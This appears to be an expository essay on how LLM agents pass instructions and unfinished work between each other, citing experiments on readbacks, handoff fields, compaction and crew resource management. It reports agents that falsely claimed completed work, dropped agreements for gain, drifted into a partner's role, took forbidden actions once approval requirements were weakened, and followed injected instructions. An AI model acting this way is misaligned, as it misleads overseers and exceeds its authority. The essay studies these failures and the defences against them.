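A receiver can also ask a question when it lacks a fact. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested when this helps. One agent had an error code, and another had a manual listing a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Their delivered messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other could send just the relevant entry, and the team answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual didn't know the code and had to send as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 correctly.

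The advantage of asking first disappeared when the researchers packed the manual into a compact code. All of it then fitted within 64 tokens, and both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. Asking first had helped because space was short and the sender had no information about which facts mattered. If a sender can fit every relevant fact into a short message, the receiver may not need to ask.

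Having all the facts didn't guarantee a correct answer. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the compact table arrived complete, but the model reading it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers gave it more room to reason. Confirming that the table had arrived would not have revealed the three mistakes.

Some agents also skipped the question. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 cases right with this method, compared with 37 when the other agent just sent what would fit. If a readback is optional, weaker models may leave it out too. Software can prevent this by continuing only once the required field contains a value.

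Another of their tests suggests that a confidence score is a poor substitute for a restatement. One agent knew what a customer had ordered, and the other knew a product's specifications. When each reported only the probability that the product matched the order, the best way of combining the reports gave 44 correct answers out of 60. When the second agent passed on the specifications, all 60 answers were correct. An agent that replies "I'm 95 percent sure I understand" similarly leaves out the content that the sender needs to check.

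### Commitments that software can check

Agents may not follow a plan even if both understand it. A language model that reviewed the conversations from Yao and colleagues' resource game found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 percent of the rounds where the pair asked for more than the supply. Sometimes an agent forgot the split it had proposed and worked out a new one. In other cases, an agent switched to a plan that would earn it more after its partner had accepted its proposal.

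Better information did little to prevent abandoned agreements. When one pair of models could see each other's projects in full, the share of rounds with mistaken beliefs about the partner fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewing model agreed only moderately with human reviewers, but the difference between the two declines is large.

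Broken promises also appeared in the programming tasks. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined code. Its partner could not have found out earlier because it had no access to the first agent's copy. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32 percent to broken or uncheckable commitments, 42 percent to agents that ignored what their partner had said it was doing, and 26 percent to poor communication. A readback would mainly address the failures caused by poor communication.

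*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes commitments between agents easier to check. Its agents share work in the video game Minecraft, where one might provide planks and the other make a table. An agent proposes what it will do and what it wants its partner to do next. The partner can accept, reject or counter the proposal. An acceptance refers to the proposal instead of repeating it, much like a WILCO by data link. Software checks that the two agents' plans fit together before either acts, and later inspects their inventories to confirm that one gave the other the planks.

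The software checks separately whether the agents kept their commitment and whether they completed the original task, because two agents can agree on the wrong plan and carry it out perfectly. Likewise, agents that do what they confirmed in a readback may still not do what the person wanted.

Small models trained to use the compact proposals completed as many tasks as models using free-form messages, and their median time to reach a commitment was 68.2 percent lower. With a larger DeepSeek model, both methods completed nearly all tasks, but free-form messages used 2.8 times as many output tokens. The small models' speedup came more from brevity than from structure, since they took almost as long as with free-form messages when they wrote out the full field names.

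Agents that share a fixed set of skills can therefore confirm a division of work with little effort. But those skills leave little room for a misreading like that of "clear", so the experiment doesn't show how often a restatement would catch such a mistake.

Programming work is more varied, but software can still check it. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents record what they have agreed each part of a program will provide to the others. When an agent submits its part, software compares the code with the latest agreement and rejects code that doesn't match. If the agreement changes, any agent that depends on it must read the new version before finishing.

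The proportion of tests passed was on average 28.2 percent higher than for a team that used free-form messages, and the work took 16.5 percent less time. The system also delivered useful findings to agents when they opened the relevant code, so the gains can't all be credited to the checks. The checks cover things such as names and the form of inputs, and can miss code that has the right form but does the wrong thing. Requiring an agent to read a revised agreement also doesn't ensure that it understands the revision. Having the agent restate the revision could help check this.

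### Agreement without checking

A checker that approves whatever it sees has an *h* close to zero. Some agents in the resource game behaved rather like this. They usually made explicit proposals in the first message, before either agent had explained what it needed. In the first round of games with unchanging projects, agents followed 20.4 percent of these proposals exactly, and about two in five of those they followed fell short of the best joint result. Over the whole experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 44 percent of such proposals, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5 mini.

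Persuasive reasoning can make the problem worse. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model answer medical questions separately, then let one revise its answer after seeing another's.

| What the reviser saw | Wrong answers corrected with a correct peer | Correct answers kept with a wrong peer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the peer | 7% | 98% |
| The peer's answer | 39% | 80% |
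| The peer's answer and full reasoning | 80% | 42% |

Seeing a peer's full reasoning helped a model whose answer was wrong, but led most models with a correct answer to abandon it. A structured instruction to verify the peer's message made the models keep more correct answers but fix fewer wrong ones. The instruction made them more cautious about changing their answers, but not consistently better at telling good advice from bad.

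For readback, this suggests that the checker should see what the receiver plans to do, but not its argument for doing it. The accounts agent, for example, could mislead the checker by arguing convincingly that removing the flags would get suppliers paid on time. Better still, the checker could write down the first action it expects before it reads the restatement. No direct test supports either measure, and stronger models may be harder to mislead.

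Completing a confirmation can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions. They felt better understood than the others, but spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to accept an error if one of the questions had touched on that part of the decision.

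A manager who sees that two agents have "confirmed" a payment might relax in the same way. Showing the manager the restated amount and limit would at least give them something to check.

### When an agent takes on its partner's role

A checker must also remember whose interests it represents. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles, such as a customer booking a room and a hotel selling one. Sometimes the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and offered a package, which the hotel agent accepted. This behavior, which the paper calls echoing, occurred in 5 to 70 percent of conversations about purchases, depending on the model and the kind of sale.

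Echoing, in which an agent drifts into the other agent's role, began on average around the seventh or eighth turn. Models that reasoned before answering did this only slightly less often, at 32.8 percent compared with 37.7 percent for the others. It was easy to overlook because it occurred even in conversations that ended in a completed deal. A customer agent that has drifted into the hotel's role could restate the booking accurately and still approve terms its user would reject.

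The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, which reduced echoing to about 9 percent. But it was tested only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates, so 70 and 9 percent are not before-and-after figures for the same models.

The role field takes only a few tokens per message, so it is easy to add to a readback. The late onset is also a reason to confirm important terms early, or to have a new agent do the final check after seeing the user's original request but not the long negotiation. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns worked less well because it disrupted the conversation.

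### An accurate readback of a false claim

Suppose a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 and says that Alice, a manager, has approved refunds of up to $200 for this order. The payments agent restates the amount, the order and the approval correctly, and the customer-service agent confirms them. If Alice never approved anything, the readback has only repeated a false claim. The customer-service agent may have invented the approval or followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

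The payments agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the sender's word. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying messages". A separate service records approvals and tool results in a log that the agents cannot alter. The sender attaches the relevant records, and the receiver's software verifies their digital signatures and checks whether the records support the claim. It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's own report cannot count as proven.

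The details matter because an agent can choose misleading names. It could label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved" and get a person to approve it, so the receiver's software checks what the person actually approved. An agent can also pass on a permission only with the same limits or tighter ones, so it couldn't raise Alice's $200 to $2,000.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a false claim or some other deception. The system rejected 626 of the 712, accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven, and accepted 10 without one. Plain A2A accepted all 712 because it has no means of checking such claims. Verification took about a millisecond, far less than another exchange between models. However, Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so attackers may find methods that the test doesn't include.

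The evidence is only as trustworthy as the service that records it, and it doesn't show whether a past result is still true. In all 10 accepted deceptions, the sender cited a real event whose result no longer held. For example, a program had passed its tests but failed them after someone changed the code. Before acting on a claim that can go out of date, the receiver should repeat the check itself.

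## Handing unfinished work from one agent to another

A readback confirms one instruction, but an agent that stops partway through a job has more to pass on, including what it has done, what it has learned, what remains and what the next agent must not do. Agents hand off unfinished work when their context window fills up, when a job moves to a specialist, or when designers switch to a cheaper or stronger model.

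### The same handoff as a summary and in fields

Suppose the accounts agent now knows that it should investigate and settle the fourteen flagged invoices, but hold any over $10,000 for the finance manager. Halfway through, its context window fills up, and it writes a summary for a new agent:

"I've been through about half of the flagged invoices, and they were fine. The supplier on 2208 seems to have new bank details. 2211 is quite large, so it may be worth checking with finance. The rest should be straightforward. It all needs to be done by Friday."

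The new agent can't tell which invoices the first one has paid, so it might pay one twice. The finance manager's approval was also required but is now only suggested. Fields adapted from SBAR and I-PASS would make both problems less likely.

| Field | What the accounts agent writes |
|---|---|
| State | "I have settled and paid 2201 to 2207. 2208 to 2214 are still flagged and unpaid." |
| Evidence | "The payment log shows the seven payments. I matched each to its purchase order. I haven't opened 2212 to 2214." |
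| Open actions | "Investigate 2209, 2210 and 2212 to 2214 by Friday. Ask the supplier on 2208, at the address we already hold, to confirm its new bank details." |
| Blockers | "STOP: don't pay 2211, which is for $14,200. It needs approval, which only the finance manager can give. Until then, leave it flagged and request approval." |
| Contingencies | "If the supplier hasn't confirmed by noon on Thursday, leave 2208 unpaid and tell the purchasing agent." |
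| Synthesis by receiver | "You've paid seven. I'll start by opening 2209. I won't pay 2208 until the supplier confirms, or 2211 until the finance manager approves. Have you already asked the finance manager?" |

The state field covers roughly what SBAR puts under Situation and Background, while open actions, contingencies and the synthesis come from I-PASS. Evidence has its own field because the new agent may need to check a claim when the first agent is no longer available. Blockers have a separate field because a condition such as the finance manager's approval can easily get lost among ordinary tasks. The question at the end of the synthesis is useful only if someone can answer it, so the software should keep the first agent available until the second has finished asking.

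### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to blockers in handoffs. They describe a blocker with four fields:

- stop status: the action is forbidden for now
- prerequisite: what has to happen first
- authority: who can settle it
- fallback: what to do in the meantime

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes, in which six model configurations handled invented office tasks such as exporting customer data. In each episode, a reviewer with all the facts identified the blocker, another model call wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a list. The executor saw the handoff but not the full policy. The reviewer was right in every episode, and nobody granted any approval during an episode, so any weakening of the blocker must have come from the handoff.

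In one task, the reviewer noted that a vendor summary needed a security review before it could go out. The handoff included this requirement but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

| What the handoff did with the blocker | Episodes | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
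| Passed it on directly (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it in several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case from the past | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it but kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

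A blocker counted as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off or left out something the executor needed. The 97.2 percent figure comes from 72 episodes, and a single model response simulated all the steps of compression, so real chains of agents might do better or worse. The last row is the best evidence for fields, because no executor took a forbidden action even though compression still damaged more than a quarter of the blockers.

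The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, DS-V4-Pro without reasoning weakened 70.4 percent of blockers, while GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7 percent. In a smaller additional test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning weakened 2.9 percent.

### Which field stopped the forbidden action

Sun and colleagues tested whether repairing a handoff would change the executor's behaviour. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all with a weakened blocker, inserted some or all of the missing fields, and ran each version through two executors, giving 128 runs per condition.

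| Fields restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

Stop status mattered most for behaviour, which was clearer in a separate test that added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. The stop label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, compared with 10.9 percent for the fallback, 21.9 percent for the authority and 73.4 percent for the prerequisite. An executor that knows an approval is missing may still go ahead, as in the vendor example, unless the handoff also states that the action is forbidden without that approval.

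The set-up favoured the stop label, however, because the executor's baseline policy treated an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as advice. The executor also had to choose only a single action, so the other fields could make little difference. An agent that knows only that it must not pay invoice 2211 will avoid the mistake, but it won't know whom to ask or when it may continue.

### A safe action from a damaged record

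The final action is a poor test of a handoff, because an executor can avoid a forbidden action even when the handoff is faulty. Sun and colleagues reused the same 64 handoffs without repairing them, so 95.3 percent still contained a weakened blocker, and changed the executor's instructions. A mild reminder to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and a strict one cut them to zero.

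The handoffs look successful only if we judge them by the agents' actions. Suppose the new accounts agent checks approvals, leaves invoice 2211 unpaid, and later passes the same summary to a third agent. If the third agent has no instruction to check approvals, it has only the remark that 2211 "may be worth checking with finance". A program that used the summary to list invoices ready for payment would have the same problem.

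The authorisation check is still useful because it can catch a blocker that the note omitted. Designers need to test the note separately.

### How rules disappear from an agent's own summaries

An agent can also hand work over to itself. When its context window is nearly full, the software running it prompts it to summarize its work so far, removes the older text and lets it continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

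*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules through long programming tasks. The agent had to recreate a program and was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the software asked the agent to keep constraints. Each summary drew on the one before, so the agent could not reliably recover a rule once a summary had omitted it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

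This barely showed in task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no clear difference to the results. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the files don't contain the user's prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries likewise lost only 6.2 percent of the users' feature requirements, but 35.9 percent of their instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone.

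In the runs by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so their results don't show that lost rules caused it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effect of losing rules on behaviour more directly. Agents crossed the boundary in 87 percent of runs when compaction left out the constraints, but in none when the shortened context kept them.

Rules and blockers may be lost from a summary even when the request for it is better worded. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a compressor with no way to recognise a rule shortens it like any other sentence. Adding a step that detected rules and restored them after compression recovered many of them. A simpler measure is to keep known rules and blockers out of the summary and have software copy them word for word into every new context. ICAO similarly requires anyone who relays a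 clearance to use the exact words.

### What notes save a coding agent

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work a new agent saves when its predecessor leaves a record. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B started 75 programming tasks, and the researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the code, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, a successor received the same partly changed files, either alone or with one of three records: the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or structured notes.

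The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, counting each action and each tool result as one step.

| Successor | Files alone | Full log | Free summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% | 41 steps, 52.5% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% | 73 steps, 49.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

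Any kind of record reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 59 percent. The full log gave the largest reductions, while notes gave reductions of 20 to 46 percent. The reductions are smaller when each run is compared with the files-alone run from the same handoff point. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95 percent confidence interval for this paired reduction is 1 to 18 percent.

The effect on the number of tasks solved was less consistent. All three successors solved significantly more tasks with the full log, but only Devstral did with notes. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the problem, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. On the 110 unfinished tasks that had no new faults, Gemma solved slightly fewer with either kind of note than with the files alone.

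Structured notes did about as well as free summaries, perhaps because the successor in these tasks could recover information missing from the handoff. For example, if it didn't know whether a test had passed, it could run the test again. The executor in Sun's experiment could not recover lost information because it had no access to the full policy.

The form of the notes also affected whether individual tasks were solved. In one case, the successor solved the task only when given structured notes, which named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed with them but succeeded with the free summary.

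Software filled half of the fourteen fields from logs and the state of the files, including which files had changed and the result of the latest test. A model wrote the rest, such as its understanding of the problem, remaining doubts and the recommended next step. This division is worth copying because it prevents the model from making mistakes when writing down facts that software can record. The successor also had instructions to treat the notes as history and check important claims before relying on them.

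The full log saved the most steps, but it made the successor's opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. The successor still read less text in total than with the files alone, because it needed fewer steps. The comparison leaves out the work of writing the notes.

### When the writer hasn't worked it out

The first agent already knew the blockers and test results or could look them up. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied knowledge that takes several attempts to work out. The agents explored 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent had to set two dials to match a pattern shown by lamps, then press two buttons in the right order before time ran out. Each attempt was scored out of five. Agents given the rules in a note of at most 300 characters nearly always succeeded, so a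 note that short could hold the necessary information.

All six models learned more when one agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history than when eight agents made one attempt each, with each leaving a 300-character note for the next. The last agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half to four attempts, depending on the model.

Liu divided the difference into three parts:

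*total loss = loss from changing the agent + loss from compressing once + loss from compressing repeatedly*

Two further arrangements made it possible to measure each part. In one, every new agent received the full record of earlier attempts. In the other, the new agent received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the full record. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost most.

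| Arrangement | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| Full record passed to each new agent | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | 4.24 |

Changing the agent made no real difference here. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing summaries from summaries lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 percent of the total loss of 2.59. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 percent of its loss when the summary writer could read the full record. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 percent, because it was also worse at summarising the record.

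Picking the ten worst worlds for each model probably exaggerates the benefit, because some of those results will have been bad luck. The gain is still large over all 56 worlds, where writing notes of the same length from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61 percent.

A required list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 1.57 with the list and 1.65 with an ordinary note. Asking each writer to revise the previous note raised the score only to 1.98. Lengthening the ordinary note to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, perhaps because that left room for unexplained observations.

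The ledger failed because the agents writing it had too little information to record. A blinking lamp in the second attempt might make sense only alongside something that happened in the fifth, but the second agent had no reason to mention the lamp, so the fifth had no way to learn about it. On the worlds where Liu graded both kinds of note, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary notes stated 24 percent of the rules correctly, compared with 47 percent for notes written from the full record.

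### When to use fields and when to pass the record

Handoff fields are most useful when the writer knows something important that the receiver can't look up, as in Sun's experiment. They made less difference to coding agents, which could inspect the files and rerun the tests. They didn't help in Liu's worlds because the writers had not yet discovered the rules.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found that structured notes had a moderate advantage over free-form summaries. In 739 invented tasks, one model took over conversations, customer orders or reports on file work from another. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8 percent of tasks when it received a free-form summary, 52.1 percent with structured notes and 57.9 percent with the full history.

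Part of the advantage over summaries may have come from the set-up. Some summaries were cut short to match the length of the structured notes, and for file work the writer of the structured notes knew which fields the final answer needed. On 429 tasks with neither problem, structured notes still scored about 3 points higher than summaries on a 100-point scale. The benefit varied by model, and Kimi K2 averaged 9.4 points lower on the customer orders with structured notes than with the most recent part of the conversation.

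GPT-5.4 still had to work out the current state when given the full history, and it met every requirement in 57.9 percent of tasks. When the researchers supplied the correct state, it did so in 85.3 percent. Designers should therefore give the receiver an up-to-date statement of what is done and what remains, even if it can also read the whole record.

| What the next agent needs | What to pass on |
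|---|---|
| A known rule, approval requirement or completed action | Fields, which software fills or copies where it can |
| Details it can easily look up | A short note in either form, with the location of the evidence |
| Observations that nobody can explain yet | The full record, or a note written from it |

For long jobs, Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The receiver still gets a short summary, but its writer can notice when an old observation has become relevant. If nobody can keep the record, a longer summary is the next best choice.

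An agent can take the wrong action even when the record is clear. Li and colleagues looked at 114 continuations in which the structured notes recorded that a customer's address had already been updated. In two of them, both on the same task, the receiving agent updated it again. Repeating an address update is harmless, but paying an invoice twice is not, so the payment program should reject a second payment regardless of what is in the note.

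### Changing models in the middle of a task

Passing on the full record can also backfire. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks. They paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol). The new model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied what information it received about how the edits were made.

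The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and stronger models each handoff recovered. At 0, the pair solved no more tasks than the weaker model alone, and at 100, it matched the stronger model.

| What the new model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
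| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Edited files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model that took over from a weak one did better without the weak model's record, likely because the wrong turns in such a record can mislead a successor. When a weak model took over from a strong one, removing the record hurt performance, likely because the record gave useful guidance.

With the Claude models, passing the full record from Haiku to Opus cost an average of $1.61 per task and solved 69.2 percent of tasks. Abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the abandoned work, and solved 79.2 percent. With GPT, continuing was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 versus $0.51), but restarting still solved more tasks.

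This seems to conflict with Liu's advice to keep the full record. One difference is that Liu's records contained only screens and actions, while Ganz and colleagues also passed on the first model's reasoning. A stronger model might benefit from the weaker one's test results without its theories about them, but the experiment did not test this. The kind of task also matters. In web searches, where the first model gathers evidence over time, passing the full record from Luna to Sol recovered 95.8 percent of the gap, although restarting was still cheaper.

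Dropping the record also removes any rules that appear only in it. If a stronger accounts agent takes over with just the invoice files, the software still has to supply the $10,000 limit and the block on invoice 2211.

### Checking a worker's report against the logs

A handoff can also combine the worker's account with the system's records. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested this with 13 students who played a game loosely based on a nurse's shift. The students fetched medicines and carried messages for ten minutes, then wrote a report for the next player. The game logged movements and deliveries but not what the characters said, so only the player could report a patient's request.

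The software broke both sources into small facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It matched them and labelled each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or disputed. It then removed outdated facts, such as a need for medicine that the patient had since received. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a report from the remaining facts.

The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save the next player and how much its errors would add. The median saving was 549 units for reconciled reports and 159 for the players' own. Errors added a median of 46 units for reconciled reports, 136 for the players' own and 180 for reports that GPT-4.1-mini wrote directly from both sources. For reports based only on the log, the median added by errors was zero, but these reports saved less searching because the log was incomplete.

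The newer GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well when it wrote directly from both sources, so a capable model may not need the extra steps to produce an accurate report. Labelling each fact still lets someone check its source, although the final reports in this study left out the labels. Nobody continued the game from any of the reports, so the figures are estimates.

The accounts agents could use the same method. If the first agent's note lists seven payments but the payment log shows six, the handoff should state the conflict so that the new agent checks before paying anything. The log is the better source for what happened, but it won't record why the first agent distrusted the bank details on invoice 2208. On average, 35 percent of the clauses in the players' reports contained this kind of advice or experience.

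### How to test a handoff

The experiments suggest a test that examines the note before looking at what the receiver does with it.

1. **Interrupt real tasks at difficult moments.** Good choices are just after a payment, after a failed test, or while an approval is pending. Save the files and the full record, and have someone list the completed actions, open actions and blockers that a correct handoff must contain.
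2. **Write several handoffs from the same point.** Compare a free summary and structured notes of equal length with the full record and the files alone. Include a version with the correct facts copied in directly. If the model is changing, also try starting the task again.
3. **Grade each note against the list.** For every blocker, check all four fields and whether the note still forbids the action. Count false statements as well as omissions. A person or a separate model should do this without knowing how the receiver behaved.
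4. **Run the intended receiver.** Save its synthesis, then record forbidden actions, repeated actions, completed requirements and total cost, including the cost of writing the note.
5. **Repair the damaged notes and run them again.** If the receiver now behaves correctly, the note was at fault. Then remove any reminder to check for authorisation, to find out whether it was hiding the damage.
6. **Repeat the handoff several times.** Rules that survive one summary may be gone by the tenth.
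7. **Include cases where the approval has arrived.** Otherwise, an agent that refuses to do anything would get a perfect score for safety.

Comparing the note with the action shows where to look for the fault.

| | Permitted action | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Note keeps the blocker | The handoff worked in this case | The receiver ignored the note, so use software to block the action |
| Note weakens the blocker | The receiver or another check made up for the damage, but the next reader may not | The loss probably began in the note, so repair it and run the test again |

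Small tests can't rule out rare failures. Sun's repaired handoffs led to no forbidden actions in 128 runs. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no failures, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 2.3 percent here. The true uncertainty is larger because the 128 runs used only 64 handoffs. At a 2.3 percent failure rate, a company with 1,000 blocked payments would still make about 23 of them.

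## What depended on trained and accountable people

ICAO's readback requirement and the five-field I-PASS handoff form both rely on people who will follow the procedure late in a shift, with other work waiting and a superior in the room. These people need enough practice to follow it under pressure. The doctors in the nine-hospital I-PASS trial, for example, received workshops, role-play and feedback along with the form. Pilots and nurses are also accountable for following the rules and may lose their licences if they ignore them. Staff need enough shared experience to recognise an odd instruction, such as a dose ten times the usual one, even when they have heard it perfectly, and juniors must be able to tell a senior to stop.

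The last assumption was often wrong, and airlines had to create a new kind of training to correct it.

### Crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear malfunctioned. The crew stayed near the airport at low altitude for about an hour while they dealt with the fault and prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed in a wooded suburb, killing ten people, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979).

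In its statement of probable cause, reproduced in Flying's *A Watershed Event*, the board blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly when the crew mentioned it. It said the other two members of the flight crew contributed because they either did not grasp how critical the fuel situation was or did not press their concern. At Tenerife the previous year, the KLM captain had also dismissed a flight engineer's doubt about whether the runway was clear.

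The NTSB asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach "flight deck resource management", with participative management for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit. In August 1979 the FAA replied that it was preparing a bulletin urging this. NASA held a workshop on the subject the same year, and United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. The training, which became known as cockpit resource management and later as crew resource management (CRM), teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them.

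*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, describes how CRM courses changed. Early courses borrowed heavily from management seminars. Pilots took psychological tests and played games such as choosing supplies for survival on the Moon, and some dismissed the training as "charm school". Later courses dealt with briefings, workload and decisions in flight, and airlines extended them to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. Crews also practised in full simulators, where a mistake would not hurt anyone. In the 1990s several airlines began adding specific CRM behaviours to their checklists.

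### What the evidence on crew training shows

Accident rates can't show whether CRM works, because accidents are too rare and the courses vary too much. Helmreich and colleagues thought the most useful evidence came from observers who watched crews on ordinary flights, with no penalty for poor performance. A crew that coordinates well during a simulator assessment may not do so the following week. The observations showed that courses with simulator practice and regular refreshers changed how crews behaved.

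Training changed pilots only partly. Their attitudes improved after the first course but slipped over the next several years, even with refreshers. Every airline had a few pilots who rejected the ideas altogether, and remedial training did little for them. Airlines taught crews to verify and acknowledge changes to the flight computer, a form of closed-loop communication, but observers found that a significant share of the pilots they watched didn't do it. American courses also worked less well in countries where juniors are reluctant to question a superior.

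The law now requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew, but the evidence for it has not improved. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) cites two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, in which trainees valued the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour. Neither review could establish whether organisations became safer. The paper also describes complaints that some airlines have reduced the training to a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides or an online module that people take alone.

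As with standard phraseology, nobody has estimated how many accidents CRM has prevented, so designers have no known effect to try to reproduce in agents. The history suggests that telling people once to speak up is not enough, even when their licences and their own lives are at stake.

### Which human problems agents share

Agents that exchange text don't have to deal with static or accents, and they can copy a long number from the context window, whereas a pilot may have to remember it while flying. They also don't get tired. Long conversations can still cause problems, such as an agent drifting into its partner's role, but rest would not help.

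*Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) quotes Gordon Dupont's well-known list of twelve causes of error in aircraft maintenance. The list includes fatigue, but also distraction, pressure, complacency and lack of assertiveness, and agents have versions of the last four.

The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 240 tasks built from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and programming problems. In most of them, a scripted teammate creates a difficulty, and software checks whether the model under test handles it. A model's score covers only the tasks it can solve alone when it has all the facts, so a low score reflects poor teamwork more than lack of ability.

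One group of tasks resembles the Portland flight. A senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem as the main deadline approaches, and the model has to bring the team back to its goal. The five strongest models had pass rates from 67 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) to 94 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

Workload also affected whether models took the initiative. When something needed doing and nobody had asked for it, three leading models acted in 92 percent of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72 percent on a busy one. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, the day an absent colleague's order was due to go out. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders.

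### Deferring to a confident group

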